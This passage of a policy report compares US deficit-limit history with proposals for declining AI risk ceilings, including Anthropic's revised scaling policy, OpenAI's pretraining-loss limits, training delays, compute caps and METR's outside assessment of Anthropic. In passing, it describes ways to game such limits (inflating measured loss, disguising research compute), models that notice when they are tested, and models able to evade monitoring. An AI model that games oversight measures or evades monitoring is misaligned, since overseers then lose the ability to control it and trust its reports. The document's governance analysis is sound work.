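The tax law had passed the Senate by a simple majority, but cancelling its PAYGO cost took 60 votes, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes to cancel the penalty for a law that Democrats had opposed. Democrats had little reason to refuse, since the cuts would have fallen on Medicare and other benefit programs while leaving the tax cuts in place. In the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*, Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian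 think tank, gave the 60-vote requirement as the reason for using a funding bill. The headline uses an earlier, lower estimate of the tax law's cost.

Few limits remain in 2026. No statutory caps apply to FY2026 appropriations (CBO 2026). The PAYGO scorecard still stood at zero in June, according to OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026). In September, CRS suggested that Congress might consider whether to revise, replace or repeal the 2010 Act.

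One automatic cut is still in effect. The 2011 Act also imposed a yearly sequester on some direct spending, including Medicare payments. It was due to end in FY2021, but the laws listed in OMB (2025) have extended it through FY2032.

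## 2023 to 2026: limits on AI risk and how they have been revised

AI developers rarely state in numbers how much catastrophic risk they would accept. Most of their limits are capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The safety policy of Anthropic, which develops Claude, sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so it has no figure that could fall over time. In November 2026, leaders at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI proposed limits on how well a model predicts text and how soon a new model may help build the next one, both of which are measurable stand-ins for risk.

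### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. The voluntary policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required the next level's safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It also promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A second version, in October 2024, kept that basic commitment.

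The policy tied safeguards to capabilities and had no schedule for reducing risk. If safeguards improved as fast as models became more dangerous, the risk would stay roughly level.

According to Anthropic (2026), some of what the company hoped for did happen. To meet the level 3 standard, it built better filters to block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and it put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

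The thresholds were harder to use than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In unclear cases the company added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and other developers to do the same.

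Anthropic had expected governments to help by the time models became capable enough to require the higher levels, but federal action in the United States had been slow. Some of the safeguards for those levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protecting models from theft by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

### Version 3.0

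On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. The announcement does not mention the pause. It describes the new commitments as "more realistic" and says that Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to carry them out alone.

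Two kinds of publication replaced much of the old commitment. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself goals and publicly grades its progress. The early goals included finding a better way to test its systems for weaknesses than paying outsiders to report them, and keeping central records of all its critical development work. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". If it misses one, it must say so publicly, but it can keep training.

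Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how large the overall risk is. Each report must address any gap between the company's own safeguards and what it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic's models did not yet require this in February.

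Anthropic's stronger reason for dropping the pause is that one company may be unable to achieve some safeguards alone, so a promise to wait for them could mean stopping indefinitely while competitors continued. The ambiguity of tests is a weaker reason, because the company already had a workable answer when it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which was to assume it had and add the safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the levels that would require safeguards it might not achieve alone, much as Congress raised the FY1988 deficit target two days before the fiscal year began.

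Readers may learn more about the company's risks from the Risk Reports than they did from the old thresholds. But any consequence of the reports depends on public reaction, while the pause would have had a consequence regardless of how the public reacted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a looser promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. No test would force the company to stop, so the decision is left to its own judgment. Amodei writes that the risks can never be precisely zero but that good choices can make them "very small", without saying how small.

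The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind these promises. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to speed up. If Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", as he thinks, the better practices don't make up for the extra speed.

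### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit that developers could measure more precisely than biological risk. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and training rewards successful attempts.

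Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. A computer splits a text into *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct token before seeing it:

*Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N*

The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 0.11 if the probability is always nine tenths. A lower loss means better predictions, so developers who accept a limit on loss agree not to go below it. Researchers also use perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss.

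In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that the other methods mainly harness it. He publishes OpenAI's loss figures and proposes loss as a measure for comparing developers. In the paragraph about limits, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki writes that more "transformative capabilities" are likely once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behavior to work less well by then, and models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

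He therefore proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Developers would then agree on further limits.

Pachocki's limits would allow more capable models as oversight improved, but on no set dates. A declining AI risk ceiling would instead require risk to fall on a schedule. The two could be compatible if, at each step, better oversight reduced risk by more than the new capabilities increased it, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't include a measure of the remaining risk.

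OpenAI staff said at the time that this was not yet a specific proposal. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, endorsed it and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a developer had complied.

The published figures suggest that there may be little time to prepare. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the research group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss across the 13 models OpenAI had included fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who had used the old trend to set dates for loss limits would have expected four and a half years to prepare for a drop of 0.1, which takes less than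 eight months at the new rate.

That acceleration could be partly an artifact of how it was measured. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of text from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this may explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that explanation is possible but unlikely.

### What a limit on loss would miss

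Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Different developers' loss figures are hard to compare, loss does not show which dangerous things a model can do, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but wrote that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

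First, it does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
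| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. According to Kaplan, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

OpenAI's history supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from the later stages of training. A limit on loss set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but otherwise had little effect until GPT-5.3. It would have more effect now, because pretraining has started to improve quickly again.

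In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would put more people and computing power into later stages of training.

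That shift is another of Kaplan's objections, because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore slow progress while making the models that developers build less safe.

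Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give the extreme example of a company that trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single such token in the test would make the model's loss infinite. The model would still be about as useful as before, but its measured loss would place it far from the limit.

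An auditor would notice that trick, but others are harder to judge. A company might change how it splits text into tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at once, and could have good technical reasons for either. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their results. Davidmanheim points out in the LessWrong post that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and the logarithms add up to 900 for both. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens gets a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,200 gets 0.75 and appears much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct. The arithmetic probably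 is easy, but Davidmanheim notes that the company disadvantaged by a simple comparison has to persuade the others to adjust the rule.

Another objection applies to most ways of slowing AI down. While a limit holds, researchers can keep discovering better training methods without using them on large models. If the limit ends, a company breaks it, or someone steals the methods, models could improve very quickly and almost catch up with where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They would reduce it by also restricting research into better pretraining methods, but that research would be much harder to monitor than a number at the end of training.

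They still support a limit on loss, even in its simple form, because they think delaying new capabilities has some value even if progress is faster afterward, and because developers could improve a flawed standard once one existed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on the LessWrong post, disagrees and calls limits on the creation of capable models "a fundamentally bad way" to slow development. He doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue, which Pachocki's plan would require before developers could cross a limit.

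Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because often only a developer's staff can use its most capable models. These measures would be harder to game than loss alone. But developers would again have to decide whether an ambiguous result meant that a model had crossed a threshold, which is the problem that led Anthropic to revise its own policy.

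### A waiting period and a proposed law

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed a limit on time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he presented the essay as a second part to his September essay, which had called for slower development. In September he had asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has since begun working with some.

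The new essay is an early outline for legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems can improve AI and regulate the overall pace of development. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits when they cause harm.

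The speed limit, the most specific part, would require a company that finishes a model that advances the frontier to wait before using it for AI research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

The wait is meant to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Training a major model now takes months, so two weeks makes little difference. The wait would matter more if AI made each round much faster, which is what worries Amodei.

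A waiting period is easier to verify than a capability threshold or a loss figure, although auditors would still have to decide which models advance the frontier and what counts as AI research. It does not limit how much a model can improve in one round. It also creates an overhang, since a company could keep developing stronger models during the wait and start using them all when it ended.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". The delay is voluntary and one-time, and unlike the pause in the 2023 policy, it does not depend on safeguards reaching a particular standard.

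### Limits on computing power

Other proposals would limit the computing power that companies use to develop stronger models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing power without the policy and 20 percent with it.

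Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not be reliable enough during a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to disguise research as something else. They think more thorough audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

A limit stated as a percentage would also loosen as companies bought more chips. If a company's total computing power grew to 3.3 times its original size, 20 percent of the new total would equal 66 percent of the original. To keep the amount of research constant, the permitted share would have to fall as the total grew.

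A cap on the computation used to train a single model would loosen for another reason. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cap at that level would have allowed those models.

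The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the following years as training became more efficient. His essay gave no figures or dates. The proposal is close in form to a declining AI risk ceiling, but most of the decline would only offset better algorithms. The capability of the most capable model anyone could legally train would fall only if the cap fell faster than training efficiency improved.

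Setting the schedule in advance would require forecasting how quickly training will become more efficient. Suppose a government starts with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and halves it every year because it expects training to become twice as efficient each year. After three years the cap is 1.25 × 10²⁵. If training has actually become four times as efficient each year, the cap should be about 1.6 × 10²⁴, so the government's cap is eight times too high.

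A government could avoid relying on the forecast by adjusting the cap each year for measured progress, but it would then depend on companies to disclose how efficient their training had become. Outsiders overestimated the computing power used to train Claude models until Anthropic corrected them in December 2026. Without such disclosures, a regulator could easily underestimate efficiency gains and lower the cap too slowly.

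## What the budget record suggests about a declining AI risk ceiling

### Why a constant ceiling is not enough

A ceiling that stays at the same level, however low, lets risk accumulate. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent over a century and more than 99 percent over 500 years. If r₁ is the risk in the first year, r₂ the risk in the second and so on, then:

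*Chance of catastrophe within n years = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)*

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) applies this reasoning to much smaller risks. Someone who keeps taking a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin will almost certainly lose everything eventually. The paper concludes that people should treat total ruin as inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it, but that follows only if they keep taking the risk at the same level.

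It is possible to avoid catastrophe forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A risk that starts at 1 percent and halves every year adds up to 2 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is just under 2 percent. But a falling risk doesn't always have a finite total. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the total grows without limit. A catastrophe is then certain to happen eventually, although the chance of one in the first thousand years is only about 7 percent. For the next few decades, the size of the early risks matters more than whether the total is finite.

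*Survival Strategies* (2008) converts a falling risk into "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would carry the same total risk. If the risk falls by 40 percent a year, the whole future is about as dangerous as 2.5 years at the starting level. This works only if the entire risk keeps falling, since any part that stays constant will eventually dominate the total. Toby Ord, quoted in *What is existential security?*, similarly wants humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level, keep reducing it afterward, and set a "strict risk budget" for its entire future. The post adds that this might not require ever-increasing effort, because better institutions also reduce risk in later periods.

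These formulas don't show that a developer can meet a yearly ceiling by spreading the same total risk over more years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of operating models at a given level of capability, which accumulates over time, from the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Suppose a developer plans ten advances, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6 percent whether it makes them all in one year or one a year for ten years. The slower plan would satisfy a yearly ceiling of 1 percent without making anyone safer, much as the Pentagon's early payday lowered the FY1990 deficit without saving money. Slowing down helps if developers use the extra time to make each advance less dangerous, but it can add risk if the models already in use are dangerous.

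### An invented example on the deficit schedule

The table below sets the first year's ceiling at an invented 1 percent chance of catastrophe and scales later years in proportion to the deficit figures. It shows what the looser schedule and the missed targets would mean if the deficits measured risk, and is not a forecast.

| Year | Original schedule (%) | 1987 schedule (%) | Path of actual deficits (%) |
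|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.37 | n/a |
| 7 | n/a | 0.16 | n/a |
| 8 | n/a | 0 | n/a |
| Chance of catastrophe over the whole period | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The original schedule allows a total risk of about 3.1 percent and the 1987 schedule about 4.5 percent. A risk that followed the actual deficits would total 5.1 percent in only five years and end at about the level where it began. If it then stayed at 1.28 percent for another 50 years, the total would pass 50 percent. This failure to bring the risk down would be a much worse result of the missed targets than the difference of two percentage points between the first and last columns.

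Published figures for AI risk vary so widely that 1 percent could be far too high or far too low. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses these numbers in a model, warns that they describe a scenario and are not estimates. At the other extreme, American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

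The comparison between deficit targets and AI risk is original to this report, as are the five inferences that follow and any unattributed argument about AI.

### A fixed schedule after a bad year

The budget record first suggests that a path set years ahead can become unreachable after one bad year. After one such year, FY1990, the required cut rose from $16 billion to $83 billion, and more than half of the increase came from the scheduled fall in the target.

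A risk schedule would work the same way. In the table's 1987 column, the ceiling falls from 0.58 to 0.37 percent between the fifth and sixth years, a 36 percent reduction. If the actual risk had jumped to 1.28 percent in the fifth year, meeting the sixth-year ceiling would require a 71 percent reduction. Sudden jumps are plausible because AI progress is uneven. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast in 2026, and a schedule written in 2024 would probably not have allowed for that.

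However, a developer can stop training new models, whereas the government could not stop paying interest on its debt. A developer could therefore always reduce the risk from new training in time to meet a lower ceiling. Stopping would do less to reduce the risk from models already in wide use, and very little for models that anyone can download. It would also be extremely expensive, and Congress changed its schedule twice to avoid a smaller shock.

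There is also less reason to relax a risk ceiling after a bad year than to relax a deficit target. A recession is a reason to allow a larger deficit, but an unexpectedly dangerous year in AI is no reason to allow more danger in the next one. The budget record suggests that a government would probably abandon a fixed path after a shock, but it doesn't show that a government should abandon a declining risk ceiling.

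### Penalties that grow with the miss

Congress allowed small sequesters and stopped large ones. The cuts of 4 to 5 percent in 1986 stayed in force. In 1989, cuts of about the same size lasted nine weeks, and Congress kept roughly a third of them. In 1990, when the formula required cuts of more than 30 percent, Congress suspended them five times and then cancelled them. These are only three cases, but they fit the idea that a penalty scaled to the size of the miss becomes less credible as the miss grows.

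Anthropic's promise to pause had the same property. The further its safeguards fell behind its models, the longer the pause would have lasted, and the company dropped the promise when it concluded that one company might never achieve some of the safeguards alone. It had already dropped a commitment that made the promise more believable, since a company that hasn't saved for a pause has a stronger reason to decide that it doesn't need one. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that a later version left this out.

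A threat can be useful even if nobody intends to carry it out. The threat of an $83 billion sequester probably helped start the talks that led to nearly $500 billion in savings. But those talks also produced a much higher deficit target, and AI developers under similar pressure might agree to raise the risk limit without reducing risk.

A smaller penalty, however, would leave the danger in place after a large overrun. One solution is to repeat a small penalty. For example, a developer above the ceiling could lose 10 percent of its remaining training compute each month until its risk came down. It would have 53 percent left after six months and 28 percent after a year. The first cut would be small enough for people to believe it would be imposed, but the process might be too slow if the risk were rising quickly.

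### Forecasts by interested parties

From 1987, OMB's deficit forecast determined whether automatic spending cuts, called a sequester, took effect, and OMB worked for a president who usually wanted to avoid them. Its October 1988 forecast avoided a sequester that CBO's more accurate forecast would have required, although the evidence that OMB's forecasts were generally biased is mixed.

AI developers have at least as much at stake. Collman and colleagues argue that developers are under pressure to avoid making an honest estimate of total risk, because it would discourage investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should exist. None of the five safety frameworks they reviewed stated how much remaining risk the developer would accept.

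An optimistic forecast is also harder to expose in AI than in budgeting. Within a year, anyone could compare OMB's October 1988 projection with the actual deficit. But if a developer puts its yearly risk at 0.5 percent when the true figure is 1 percent, a year without a catastrophe is likely either way. Even 50 years without one would have a probability of 78 percent at the lower risk and 61 percent at the higher, so they would be weak evidence of which figure was right.

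The best objection is that interested parties usually know the most. An outsider without a developer's data could easily make larger errors, and CBO, though independent, still missed the FY1993 deficit by $85 billion. Whether outsiders can get enough information to do better is partly an empirical question, which METR and Anthropic tested in 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

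In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speedup of more than two times plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was therefore close to Anthropic's best guess, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to doubling its pace. The public report did disclose that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

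METR then did its own investigation, with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

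METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's share alone amounts to a speedup of about 1.7 times, so Anthropic might not have crossed a threshold that counted only AI's contribution.

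METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. CBO, by contrast, published its assumptions, so anyone could see why, in October 1989, its sequester would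 have been $25 billion larger than OMB's.

METR also depends on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the project's design, including an option for companies to leave silently. Even so, in May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

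The assessment is good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot when a developer gives them access, and that their account can be less reassuring than the developer's own. It is weaker evidence that they could operate a ceiling, because METR measured how fast models were improving, which is easier than measuring the chance of catastrophe, and its estimate still ranged from well below the threshold to well above it. A law would have to specify who bears that uncertainty. It could require the developer to show that even the high end of the range is under the ceiling, just as nuclear operators must prove their reactors safe. But with ranges this wide, a developer could fail the test even if its true risk were well under the ceiling.

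The redaction problem looks easier to solve, because a regulator or a congressional committee could read the full evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for that evidence.

### Who can rewrite the limit

Congress rewrote the deficit schedule in 1987, replaced it in 1990, raised the later spending caps four times and kept trillions of dollars off the PAYGO scorecards. It usually did so when the limit was about to force a choice members wanted to avoid. The main exception was from 1991 to about 1998, when Congress mostly followed rules that were easier to obey.

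AI companies write their own safety policies, and many of those policies describe in advance when the company may relax them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models when assessing their own. This could let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency", but its October 2024 version allowed it more broadly. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a line that made its safeguards depend partly on what others did, but it removed the line that September.

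Revision is sometimes right, though. The original $108 billion target for FY1988 was out of reach, and the 1990 rules were better designed than the ones they replaced. A more important objection is that Congress was limiting itself, whereas under an AI law a government would limit companies. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and that companies must show they meet it. A company in those industries can't raise its own limit. The budget record therefore matches voluntary policies more closely than regulation, unless the government itself wants AI to advance quickly for economic or military reasons.

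### Limits on decisions and limits on totals

The 1990 rules lasted longer than the deficit targets because Congress could comply by controlling its own votes. But the rules left most of the deficit uncontrolled, and new laws caused only about 15 percent of the FY1993 overshoot.

Limits on AI developers' decisions, such as a waiting period or a cap on training compute, would have the same advantage. An auditor can more easily check whether a company waited 60 days than whether it kept the chance of catastrophe below 0.5 percent. But even if every company complied, the total risk could rise as training methods improved, more people used the models or more companies reached the frontier. Williams and colleagues describe a version of this problem. A company may judge each small increase in risk acceptable compared with what already exists, and the increases can add up unnoticed.

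A possible objection is that AI risk depends on decisions much more than the deficit does. The deficit grew because people aged and banks failed, whereas a more dangerous model exists only because a company decided to train it. If rules covered everyone who could make such a model, limits on those decisions might control most of the total risk. Covering everyone would be hard, because they include foreign companies and people who modify downloaded models.

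GAO's 1994 suggestion might combine the two kinds of limit. Developers would be responsible for following rules about their decisions. Independent assessors would estimate the total risk at regular intervals and compare it with the ceiling. If the estimate exceeded the ceiling, the legislature would have to vote either to tighten the rules or to openly accept the higher risk.

### Reductions from the current level

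A law could avoid unreachable targets by requiring a set reduction from the current risk, similar to Reischauer's proposal for fixed yearly savings. Suppose the ceiling starts at 1 percent and each year's risk must be 20 percent below the last. In the terms of *Survival Strategies*, this amounts to five years at risk, and the total risk over an unlimited future is about 4.9 percent.

If a shock raises the risk to 1.28 percent in the fifth year, the next limit is about 1.02 percent, compared with 0.33 percent on the original fixed path. The rule stays achievable, but the total risk over an unlimited future rises to about 9 percent because every later year starts from a higher level. The fixed path would have kept the total lower if it had been followed.

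The rule also gives developers a reason to overstate the starting level of risk, so that later reductions look larger. Budget negotiators had a similar problem with baselines. An independent estimate of the starting level would help, and so would a second, absolute ceiling set high enough that only a severe shock could push risk above it.

### Past overruns and revisions

The 1985 Act never required Congress to make up for past overshoots, although each one added to the debt. Ord's idea of a total risk budget suggests that AI developers should make up for theirs. If they used more of the budget than planned in one year, they would have less left for later years.

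The comparison with debt is weak here. A government still owes the money from a past deficit, with interest, but if humanity survives a dangerous year, that danger is over, and a stricter limit the next year does not undo the risk already taken. Past overruns are more useful as evidence of how accurately a developer estimates its risk. If assessors later conclude that a developer underestimated its risk by half, they have good reason to double its next estimate. A law could also carry over safety work that the developer promised and did not finish.

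Rules meant to make revision difficult can fail. Congress canceled the PAYGO penalty for the 2025 tax law despite the 60-vote requirement, because both parties disliked the penalty. The form of a revision may matter more, since the spending caps, which Congress could loosen only by agreeing on new numbers, held better than PAYGO. When Anthropic dropped its pause, it did not mention the pause in its announcement. A law on AI risk could require anyone who raises the ceiling to publish the new yearly figures and the total they imply. In the invented example, the 1987 revision would have had to include the increase in the total from 3.1 to 4.5 percent.

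The opposite danger is a ceiling so hard to change that it locks in an error. The 1987 rule against manipulating estimates of defense spending did this in 1989, when it forced OMB to use a figure that OMB's own methods contradicted. Methods for assessing AI are much less mature than budget forecasting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. A permanent limit on pretraining loss, for instance, might push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

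It would therefore make sense to have different rules for changing the method of measurement and changing the level of the ceiling. Assessors could correct the method whenever they found a mistake, as long as they published what the old method would have shown. The legislature could lower the ceiling by an ordinary vote, but raising it would take a public vote and a delay of several months. The ceiling could still be too strict, and companies outside its reach could gain ground during the delay.

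### Debt and catastrophe

The Treasury counts each year's deficit soon after the year ends, and later taxpayers can repay the debt, but catastrophic risk has no final count and the harm may be irreversible. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a deeper difficulty, which is that analysts cannot assign probabilities to the many possible catastrophes they have not yet thought of.

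These differences strengthen the inference about forecasters with a stake in the result, because no later figure would expose their optimism. They also strengthen the case for limits on decisions. A missed deficit target could be followed by a sequester, but no penalty can follow a catastrophe, so a risk ceiling has to be enforced before one happens. It is unclear whether such limits would control most of the total risk.

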